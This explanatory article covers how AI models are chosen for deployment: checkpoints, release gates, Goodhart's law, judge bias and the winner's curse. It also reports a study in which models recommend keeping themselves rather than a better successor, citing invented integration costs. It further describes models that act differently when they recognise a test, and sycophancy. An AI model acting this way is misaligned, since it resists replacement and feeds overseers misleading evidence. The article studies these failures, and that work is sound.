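# Choosing which AI model to deploy: competitive testing and the errors it introduces

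## The choice, the candidates and what a test can show

Choosing an AI model to deploy means picking one of several models, mostly based on test results, and releasing it to users. A developer such as OpenAI or Google finishes a round of training with several versions of a model and releases one of them. A bank, hospital or ministry usually doesn't train its own models, so it compares what vendors sell and signs a contract with one of them. Every model or version being considered is a *candidate*. The model already in use, if there is one, is the *incumbent*, and it stays in use if every candidate fails.

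A developer knows how each candidate was made, can run hundreds of internal tests, and can retrain. A buyer has the vendors' published scores and whatever testing it can afford, and it usually cannot find out whether a vendor's model was trained on the published test questions. Buyers still have little help. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open until the end of March 2026, says that consistent practices for automated benchmark tests "are only beginning to emerge". PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the institute has also launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets. If the datasets stay hidden from vendors, buyers should get scores on questions that no vendor could prepare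 for.

### Where the candidates come from

A large language model gets its abilities in two broad phases. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict the next token (a fragment of text), over trillions of tokens. In *post-training*, the developer turns this model into an assistant, first by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then, commonly, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training software makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

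During training, the software saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. Each is a working model, so a single training run produces several candidates. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed in accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

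More training does not always give a better candidate. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares two pre-training checkpoints, saved after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens, that were both given post-training in mathematics. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions where guessing gets about 25%, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of variety, because developers have to decide what to reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, says the usual considerations are whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Changing the weights of these *reward signals* produces a different model. OpenAI also says it often tests many small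 changes to training separately and then combines them into one candidate. The combined candidate is a new model, so good results for the separate changes are only weak evidence of how it will perform.

Training data have the same effect. While building Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, the developers took a base set of 100,000 training examples and added up to 100,000 more of one kind at a time. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the scores for each mix, and a few follow.

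| Data added to the base set | Average of nine tests | Mathematics (MATH) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2 | 74.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| Chat conversations (WildChat, OpenAssistant) | 44.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 38.5 |
| Instructions with exact constraints (Persona IF) | 45.9 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 34.2 |
| Verified solutions, mainly mathematics (Synthetic 2) | 47.3 | 82.0 | 53.4 | 26.9 |

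The average scores of the three enriched versions are within about three points of each other, but each version leads by a wide margin in a different column of the results. The instruction data lowered the model's score on a coding test by ten points. The mathematics-heavy version has the highest average, which doesn't help someone building a chat service.

Candidates bunch together this closely because they share the same pre-training and most of the same data, and because the developer has usually discarded the obviously bad ones before any formal comparison. They differ mainly in the last part of their training. When the Olmo developers continued the reinforcement learning of their largest reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

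The final choice can be a model that was not among the original candidates. For the fine-tuned stage of their reasoning models, the same developers trained with several learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step), shortlisted checkpoints by score and tested the shortlist with informal "vibe-test" questions. They ultimately kept a weighted average of two checkpoints.

### Scores, sets and gates

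Suppose an insurer wants a model that answers policyholders' questions. It writes 400 test questions with agreed answers, and a candidate gets 83% of them right. That 83% is the candidate's *measured score*, its result on the finite test the insurer ran. The insurer wants to know the candidate's *true performance*, the average result it would get on all the cases the test stands for, which here means every question policyholders will send. The insurer can only estimate true performance, because nobody can observe it.

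NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide for evaluators, developers and buyers, makes much the same distinction in different terms. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because the test questions are a sample, and another sample would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. For the insurer, this would mean that vendor A's model is better at these 400 questions but that the insurer still has little reason to prefer it. Scores also vary because a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. On GPQA, the Olmo developers measured a typical spread (standard deviation)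 of about 1.5 points between runs of one model.

The *selection set* consists of the items that decide which candidate wins. A *held-out set* consists of items that played no part in the choice and serve only to score the winner. For example, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared the starting model and five later checkpoints on 150 items, chose the checkpoint from step 100, and then ran the final evaluation on 945 separate items. Separation is a matter of degree, though. For long documents, the Olmo developers used a test called RULER to guide development and kept another, HELMET, unseen until the end. They note that the two tests overlap somewhat, mostly in the easy parts.

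A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the quality one wants. Almost every test score is a proxy, and OpenAI uses the word for its own question sets, which stand in for how useful a model is to its users.

A *gate* is a test that a candidate must pass to stay in the running, whatever its other scores, so it can eliminate the top-ranked candidate. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a small model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers compared five late checkpoints, which scored within three points of each other on the main accuracy measure. They released the one from step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four trials on real workloads. They warn that a reader who goes by the published scores will pick step 2,200 instead.

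A release gate works only if the people in charge enforce it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-first language model whose developers set their gates in advance: translation scores close to those of an earlier checkpoint, clean results on questions about the model's identity and about users in crisis, and no loss in tool use. No checkpoint met all of these requirements. The developers then waived one identity item and released a checkpoint that fails it. The paper reports the waiver, which at least lets readers judge it.

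### The four checks that OpenAI runs before a release

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI described four kinds of check on a candidate. One kind, *offline evaluations*, uses fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. These evaluations are easy to repeat, and they are good at showing small differences between candidates because every candidate gets the same questions. They can only reveal faults that someone has written a question to test for.

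Experts inside the company also spend a good deal of time using each new model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". In conversation, they can notice things that nobody planned to test for. But a handful of people can hold only a few conversations, they look hardest where they already expect trouble, and they may report only a feeling that something is off, which is hard to weigh against numerical results.

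A candidate that fails a *safety evaluation* does not launch. At the time of the post, these evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For its most capable models, it added tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its failures. A model that misled or flattered a well-meaning user could pass all of these tests. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch. In the same post, it committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking one.

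The next step is a small *A/B test*, a live trial in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. This is the only stage at which real users put their own questions to the candidate. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between answers, and patterns of use. These figures measure what people like at the moment of reading, not whether the answer was true or whether the advice turned out badly a month later. A harm that occurs once in a hundred thousand conversations may also never occur in a small trial.

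A buyer can copy most of this on a smaller scale, with its own questions, a few sceptical employees and a pilot project, but it will have to trust other people's tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

### Goodhart's law

All four checks yield proxies, and the chooser then acts on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem with this in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The phrase covers several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies. For choosing a model, the most important distinction is between selecting on a score and intervening to raise it.

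The mild form requires only selection. Someone tests several models honestly, without changing them, and picks the one with the highest score. A high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck and whatever else the test picks up, so the winner is probably somewhat worse than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is correlated with ability, so a team of tall players will beat a team chosen at random, but it will not be the best team available.

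In the strong form, somebody changes the model until its score rises, and the score can then stop tracking quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words. A scoring system that has learned this pattern will favour longer answers, and optimising for its score will make answers longer without making them better. Manheim and Garrabrant give the extreme example of a teacher who raises students' grades by altering the grades themselves.

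The effects of selection alone are not always mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, heavy selection stops being useful but does little harm. If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large values of the goal, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a *worse* result. A test with an exploitable bug might well behave like this, since a candidate that happens to trigger the bug gets a near-perfect score for reasons unconnected with quality. The risk is probably small among five checkpoints of one run, but it grows as the candidates become more numerous and varied.

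In practice the two forms mix. A developer changes its training in response to one round of scores, then picks the top scorer in the next. A buyer only picks a model, but it may rely on public benchmarks that vendors have been training towards for years.

### Four gaps between a good score and a good model

A candidate's test score can differ from its performance on other questions simply by chance. Any finite test happens to contain some questions that suit one candidate and some that suit another, and the top scorer has often had more than its share. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half of a test, its average lead over the last checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points on that half and 0.05 on the other. A larger test narrows this gap, and scoring the winner on a held-out set reveals it.

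Repeated use of the same test causes a different kind of error, because knowledge of the test leaks into the model. This can happen directly, through training data that resemble the questions, or indirectly, when developers look at the results, make changes and test again. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, demonstrated the direct route with data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from the same source rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such a gain on questions similar to the training data is poor evidence of a gain on other kinds of questions. The remedy is to test on new questions, because adding more of the old ones would not remove the error.

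A larger or fresher test does not help when the proxy omits something that matters. In the *Paritok-4B* comparison, the last checkpoint matched the wording of the larger model it had learned from most closely, so a developer using that measure would have chosen it. But it also shortened texts the least, and shortening texts was its whole job. The release tests for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 left out sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Somebody has to think of the missing quality and find a way to measure it before such a gap can be closed.

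Finally, a candidate may behave differently when it is being tested. A coding agent might ask permission before deleting files when the folder looks like an exercise, but delete without asking when the folder looks like somebody's real work. It would get a perfect score for caution on a test it recognised as an exercise, and the score would be nearly useless as a guide to how it behaves in real use. Manheim and Garrabrant call the general case adversarial, meaning that the thing being measured has its own goals and takes the measurement into account when it acts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this case aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak for it, but warned that later models might not be. The problem becomes practical with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Making a test longer, newer or better aimed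 does not solve the problem as long as the model can recognise it as a test.

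## Setting the criteria and the decision rule before testing

A team that looks at the scores first can usually find a reason to choose the model it already preferred. If that model loses on accuracy, for example, someone can point out that speed matters too. To prevent this, the team can agree in advance on a *decision rule*, which specifies what it will do for every possible set of results. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule Spotify uses for product changes. They argue that a company without such a rule cannot control how often it releases a change that doesn't help. It can calculate the error rate of each test, but not of a decision that combines the tests in an unstated way.

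*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends, as best practice, writing, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even drafting reports of the results, before starting work on the model. The guide is for outside evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly the network of AI safety institutes.

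### What to write down

The purpose of the test comes first because it determines which tasks to include. NAAIMES mentions a firm that wants a model to screen job applications. If the firm fears missing a strong applicant, it should count how many of the strong applicants the model finds. If it fears wasting interviews, it should count how many of the model's picks are strong. Two models could easily rank differently on these two counts. NAAIMES also warns that a team that automates the marking may drift towards qualities that software can mark. An insurer might then test whether an answer cites the right policy clause, but not whether a distressed customer could understand the answer.

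The team then lists the gates, with a pass mark for each, and chooses the criterion for ranking the candidates that pass. It also fixes the number of candidates, because the top score among twenty usually overstates the winner's true performance by more than the top score among three.

Sometimes nobody can set a sensible target beforehand. A company that wants to run a model on a phone may not know how much delay to accept until it sees how much quality it would gain. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) offer a method for such cases in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*. The method lets a team shortlist and evaluate candidates on the same data, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the distribution of results, such as delays, for each candidate on the shortlist. For a shortlist of a given size, the bounds get wider as the original pool grows, so the team still has to count every candidate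 in that pool honestly.

Finally, the rule should name the people who may object to the winner, and state whether an objection stops the release, delays it for another test or is only recorded. Without this, decision-makers can easily override an objection because the test results are good. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it launched a ChatGPT update that some expert testers felt was slightly off. The rule should also state who may waive a gate, and on what grounds.

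### Testing the version that will ship

Users get a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), with tools, with software that passes text back and forth, and often as a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. Changing any of these can change a model's score by more than the difference between two candidates.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9%, at a lower cost, with software that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6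 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, then compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% score for Sol that came from the standard software. A buyer who relied on that comparison would have credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it.

The usual way to compress a model is *quantization*, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. A 4-bit copy allows sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 versions of six small models. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original's, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A team that checked only quality would probably have deployed these nine.

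Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Kadadekar found the opposite for harmful requests, which two 4-bit copies of a Llama 3.2 model of the same size refused over 20 percentage points less often. The two results are compatible because the prompts and compression methods differed, but they give a team little basis for predicting the effect of compression. Both studies used small models, and large commercial ones may react differently.

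A team that compresses its winner should therefore run the gates again on the compressed copy and look at the overall rate of bad answers, because individual answers change easily. In Kaya's main test, even 8-bit copies, which round much less coarsely, got a different verdict from the original on 3 to 10% of prompts, with no significant change in the overall rate. If another company hosts the model, NAAIMES advises recording the provider and settings and comparing a small trial run with published scores, since providers sometimes serve a degraded version.

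### Gates and weighted averages

Spotify's rule mainly requires that at least one *success metric* improve and that no *guardrail metric* fall by more than a set margin. For example, a change meant to increase the minutes of music people play must not reduce the minutes of podcasts they play by more than the margin. The common alternative is to combine all the metrics into one number, usually a weighted average.

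The two approaches can choose different models. Suppose the insurer has three candidates with these invented scores, and the weights in the column headings.

| Candidate | Correct answers (50%) | Clarity (30%) | Keeping customers' data private (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 91 | 89.6 |
| B | 84 | 83 | 99 | 86.7 |
| C | 81 | 86 | 99 | 86.1 |

Candidate A has the highest average, although it gave away private data in 9% of the privacy tests. If the insurer first requires at least 98 on privacy and then ranks by correct answers, A drops out and B wins. Giving privacy a heavier weight in the average would not reliably keep a model that leaks this often from winning. B would overtake A only if the weight exceeded 41%, and a later candidate that leaked as often as A but answered somewhat better could still win.

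A weighted average makes sense when the insurer would accept less of one quality for more of another, such as slightly less clarity for more correct answers. Gates suit requirements the insurer would not trade away. A gate eliminates a candidate just below the pass mark however good it is otherwise, so the pass mark needs as much thought as the weights would.

Adding gates also raises the chance of rejecting a sound candidate, without raising the chance of accepting an unacceptable one. A candidate that is truly unacceptable on one gate still has to pass that gate by luck, whereas a sound candidate has to pass every gate. If a sound candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent gates through bad luck, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct for the number of guardrails when they plan a test, which in practice means collecting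 more data for each.

### Replacing an incumbent

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two decisions that look alike. In a *pick-the-best* test, nothing is in use yet and the team has to choose one of the candidates. The simplest policy, choosing the highest scorer, did well in their simulations at limiting *regret*, the difference in true performance between the best candidate and the chosen one. If two candidates are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one loses little performance.

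In a *champion-challenger* test, the team can keep its current model. That model has often been through several rounds of improvement, so most challengers will bring no real gain, and switching costs money. The challenger therefore needs a lead large enough that luck is unlikely to explain it.

A short calculation gives the size of that lead. Suppose the true gains of challengers over incumbents follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*², and the measurement error has mean zero and variance *e*². If the test shows a gain of *D*, the best estimate of the true gain is

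(*s*²·*D* + *e*²·*m*) / (*s*² + *e*²).

This is a weighted average of the measured gain and the gain of a typical challenger, and it moves towards the typical challenger as the test gets noisier. Adopting the challenger pays on average if the estimate is above zero, which means

*D* > −*m*·*e*²/*s*².

Suppose the average challenger is one point worse than the incumbent (*m* = −1), true gains have a standard deviation of one point (*s* = 1), and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points (*e* = 1.5). The threshold is then 1 × 2.25/1 = 2.25 points. A challenger that measures two points better has an expected true gain of −0.08 points, so the team should keep the incumbent. A measured lead of three points gives an expected true gain of only 0.23 points. If the team used four times as many questions, *e* would fall to 0.75 points and the threshold to 0.56 points.

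The team has to estimate *m* and *s* from earlier comparisons. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) states this threshold for systems that rewrite their own instructions and measures how much the rewrites help. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average effect was negative in every setting. In the worked example, 16% of challengers are truly better, which is well within that range. New models differ from rewritten instructions, however, and a developer whose last few releases were all clear improvements might reasonably assume a positive *m*, which would put the threshold below zero.

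Many companies instead use a fixed standard and adopt a change if its *p-value* is below 0.05, meaning that a gain as large as the measured one would appear less than one time in twenty if the change had no effect. In the example above, this standard gives a threshold of about 2.5 points, which is close to the calculated one only by coincidence. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) calculates that the best cut-off for one programme of experiments was nearer 0.5 than 0.05. In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, Goldberg and Johndrow (2017) use eBay data and also find 0.05 too strict in some settings. They suggest that people may keep it as rough protection against testing variant after variant until one passes.

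The formula assumes normally distributed gains, whereas Hu and Tang observed occasional disastrous rewrites. It also treats measurement errors as independent, but challengers compared with the same incumbent share that incumbent's error. In runs of many successive decisions, the acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested, including one that used a more elaborate version of this calculation, did no better than accepting every measured gain. One possible reason is that an incumbent that won by luck keeps its inflated score when the team reuses the same questions, so challengers have to beat that inflated score even without a threshold. The threshold is best suited to a single decision on fresh questions.

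### Choosing the scorer

Ordinary software can mark answers that have a checkable result, such as a sum or a working program. Free-text answers need human markers or a *judge model*, a language model that grades answers. NAAIMES asks evaluators to use the same marking scheme and the same grader for every candidate, and to compare a judge model's marks with human ones on a representative sample.

In Kaya's study, the judge model found harmful content in 21.1% of one model's replies, while Kaya's own labels implied 38.3%. The two sets of labels differed mostly on replies that a length limit had cut off just as the model began to comply. A judge that is equally lenient towards every candidate may still rank them correctly, but it can pass a candidate that should have failed a gate.

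Favouring one candidate is worse, because it can change the ranking. In the medical comparison in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen as a judge placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which is why the comparison with outside judges is important. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses how these two explanations can be confused when the judge and candidate come from the same model family.

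*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its judges favoured models from their own families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. That model also agreed least with human annotators. A team can avoid much of the risk of this bias by using a judge from a developer with no candidate model.

### Models asked about their own replacement

A company might go further and ask a model which candidate to adopt, most obviously the model it already uses. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, using 1,000 generated scenarios that each gave the scores of an old and a new system on three to five benchmarks. The new system always had the higher average score, by up to five points, with a mean lead of 1.96.

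Each model saw every scenario twice, once as the old system facing replacement (the *deployed* role) and once as the proposed successor (the *candidate* role). The scores were identical both times, so a consistent adviser would make the same recommendation in both roles. The researchers defined the self-preservation rate as the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system and switching when it was the new one. Flipping a coin would give a rate of 25%.

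The inconsistency rates of the 23 models ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, and 13 models exceeded 40%. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3%, against 20.3% for GPT-5.1, so a newer model was not necessarily more consistent. In the deployed role, models often cited integration costs or operational risks that were not in the scenario. Inconsistency was greatest when the new system led by less than two points, and real candidates are often about that close.

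Some reluctance to switch is sensible, so the researchers added a *neutral* role, in which the model compared two systems unrelated to it. In this role, models often kept the old system when the gap was small and chose the new one when it was larger. For the models with the highest rates, recommendations agreed with the neutral ones much more often in the candidate role than in the deployed role, so the distortion came mainly from the deployed role.

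More reasoning usually lowered the rate. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at low reasoning effort to 37.9% at high effort. Instructions helped only partly, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct still had a rate of 32.1% after the researchers told it to accept replacement.

These rates don't prove that the models want to survive. The prompts gave the model a stake in the outcome, and some of the effect may come from the model playing that role. Migliarini and colleagues say that they measure choices, not motives. A low rate doesn't prove good judgment either. When the researchers used real model names and published benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival in 51 to 100% of trials, even by models with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude's published results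 were stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

A team choosing a model is safest if neither the incumbent nor the candidates help make the decision. If it still wants a model's advice, it should present the systems as unnamed third parties and check that the recommendation stays the same when it swaps which one is described as the incumbent. Even a neutral model applies its own unstated standard for how large a gain justifies a switch. A team that has already set its adoption threshold can compare the measured gain with that threshold and doesn't need a model's opinion.

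## Why the top score overstates the winner

The adoption threshold in the last section applies to one challenger with one measured gain. A team with eight challengers will usually compare only the highest-scoring one with the incumbent. The *winner's curse* is the tendency of the highest of several measured scores to be too high, even if each score on its own is right on average.

### Equally good candidates

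Suppose the insurer tests two candidates with the same true performance. Each measured score is the true performance plus an error that averages to zero over many sets of questions. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. That average is unbiased, but the gap is never negative, so on average the higher score overstates true performance by half the mean gap.

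The size of this bias depends on the *standard error*, *e*, which is the standard deviation of the error in one score. If the two errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, their difference has a standard deviation of √2·*e*. The average gap between them, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 times that standard deviation. Half the average gap is therefore ½ × 0.80 × 1.41 × *e*, or about 0.56*e*.

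With *K* equally good candidates, the expected top score is

true performance + *a*(*K*) × *e*,

where *a*(*K*) is the expected value of the largest of *K* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose each of the insurer's candidates has a true accuracy of 70% on policyholders' questions, and the test has 500 items. The standard error of each candidate's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points.

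| Number of candidates | *a*(*K*) | Expected top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 72.9% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 73.6% |

With eight candidates, the insurer should expect the winner to score 72.9% on the test and then get 70% right in use. The winner's score will be too low only if all eight errors are negative, which happens about once in 256 tests.

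Going from eight candidates to sixteen adds only 0.7 points to the bias. Using four times as many questions halves the bias, to about 1.5 points for eight candidates. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that for equally good models this square-root rule holds approximately on any large test, as long as the item scores have a finite variance. The paper compares the chooser's position to holding an option. After each question, the chooser can switch to whichever model is ahead, and this freedom is worth most when the models are level.

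### The optimizer's curse

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several oil companies bid for the same field, the company that most overestimates its value tends to win and then regret it. Someone choosing among options can have the same regret without any rival bidders. Harrison and March wrote about such "postdecision surprises" in 1984. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the problem for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces the name "optimizer's curse" to their article. A similar article, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", came out a year after theirs.

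The curse applies even when some candidates are better than others. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Call the top scorer W and the truly best candidate B (they may be the same). W's measured score is at least as high as B's, and W's true performance is at most as good as B's. W's error, meaning its measured score minus its true performance, is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, because B is the best candidate whatever the test shows. So on average, W's score is too high or, at best, exactly right.

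W's error cannot be larger than the largest error among all the candidates. When the candidates are equally good, the winner is always the one with the largest error, so the 2.9 points in the example are the worst case for eight candidates with that standard error.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose the candidates' true performance varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 2.05 points. The variance of the measured scores is the sum of the two variances, 2² + 2.05² = 8.2. Real differences account for 4/8.2 of this, or about half.

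The best estimate of a candidate's true performance keeps the same share of its distance from the group's average. If *m* is the average, *s* the standard deviation of true performance and *e* the standard error, then

estimate = *m* + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (measured score − *m*).

This is *shrinkage*, the same weighted average that gave the threshold for replacing an incumbent. Among eight such candidates, the expected top score is 70 + 1.42 × √8.2, or 74.1%. By the formula, the winner's true performance is about 72.0%, so only about 2 points of its 4.1-point lead over the group's average are real.

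The insurer doesn't know *s*, but it can estimate *s*² by subtracting *e*² from the variance of the measured scores. If the result is zero or less, the test gives no evidence that the candidates differ, and the best estimate for each is the group's average. With only eight candidates, the variance of the scores is typically off by about half its size, so in this example the estimate of *s*² could easily be zero or eight instead of four. Results from earlier rounds of testing would help. In the fine-tuning runs that Chang and colleagues examined, less than a twentieth of the chosen checkpoint's lead over the last checkpoint remained on fresh questions, so a team choosing among checkpoints of one run might start from a much smaller *s* than the insurer's.

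Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, and it removes the bias completely if the assumed distribution of true values is right. Ben-Haim objects that this distribution has to come from somewhere. The choice of group matters too. If seven of the candidates are checkpoints of one model and the eighth is a different vendor's product, the average of the seven is weak evidence about the eighth, and shrinking its score towards that average could hide a real advantage. A normal distribution also treats extreme values as rare, so if candidates are usually mediocre but occasionally excellent, the formula will shrink an excellent one's score too much.

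### An inflated score can still point to the best candidate

When every candidate has answered the same number of questions, shrinkage moves all the scores toward the average by the same proportion. Their order doesn't change, so the top scorer still has the highest expected true performance. In the example, choosing the top scorer gives the insurer 72.0% on average, against 70% for a candidate picked at random. The truly best of eight such candidates would average 72.8%, so noise in the test lowers the insurer's expected performance by a little under one point.

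The chance of choosing wrongly is therefore separate from the size of the overstatement. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. The 2007 correction to their article gives these results, with the spacing and the overstatement measured in standard errors.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
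| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overstatement is greatest in the first row, but a wrong choice there does no harm because the options are identical. In the third row, the chooser finds the best option nearly three times in four and still overstates its value by half a standard error, or about 1.1 points on the insurer's test. The 2006 article gave much smaller overstatements (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the third row) because of an error in the simulation, and Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the old numbers.

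The order can change if some candidates have taken a shorter test. Suppose one candidate gets 76% on 100 questions and another gets 75% on 500. With *m* = 70 and *s* = 2, the first candidate's error variance is 21, so it keeps only 16% of its lead over *m* and its estimate is 71.0%. The second keeps 49%, so its estimate is 72.4%. The insurer should prefer the second despite its lower score.

The inflated score does the most harm when someone relies on its value rather than just the ranking. An insurer that promises its board 74% correct answers will probably have to explain why it got 72%. Pass marks have the same problem. If the pass mark is 72%, a single candidate with a true performance of 70% has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. If eight such candidates take the test, the chance that at least one passes is about three in four. So a pass mark screens out much less when a developer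 can keep submitting new versions until one passes, and even less if the developer also learns from each round of results.

### When all candidates answer the same questions

So far we have treated the errors as independent, as if each candidate had its own set of 500 questions. Usually all candidates get the same set, and if it happens to be easy, every score goes up. Each candidate's error then has a part shared by all candidates and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so it cannot change who wins, and it averages zero over possible tests. The winner's curse therefore comes only from the separate parts.

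Smith and Winkler give a small example, which Ben-Haim reprints. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser then picks an option with a high estimate. On average, the chosen estimate is too high by half the fixed amount. If the two errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the bias disappears.

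For larger groups, let *ρ* be the correlation between any two candidates' errors, and suppose it is the same for every pair. The separate part of the error has a standard deviation of *e*·√(1 − *ρ*), so the expected top score among equally good candidates is

true performance + *a*(*K*) × *e* × √(1 − *ρ*).

For the insurer's eight candidates, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected top score from 72.9% to 72.1%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 70.9%. Correlation also makes leads more trustworthy. With *s* = 2, about two thirds of a candidate's lead over the group's average is real when *ρ* = 0.5, compared with half when *ρ* = 0. The winner's absolute score remains uncertain, because an easy set of questions would have raised the group's average too. The insurer may therefore know quite well which candidate is best without knowing how many policyholders it will answer correctly.

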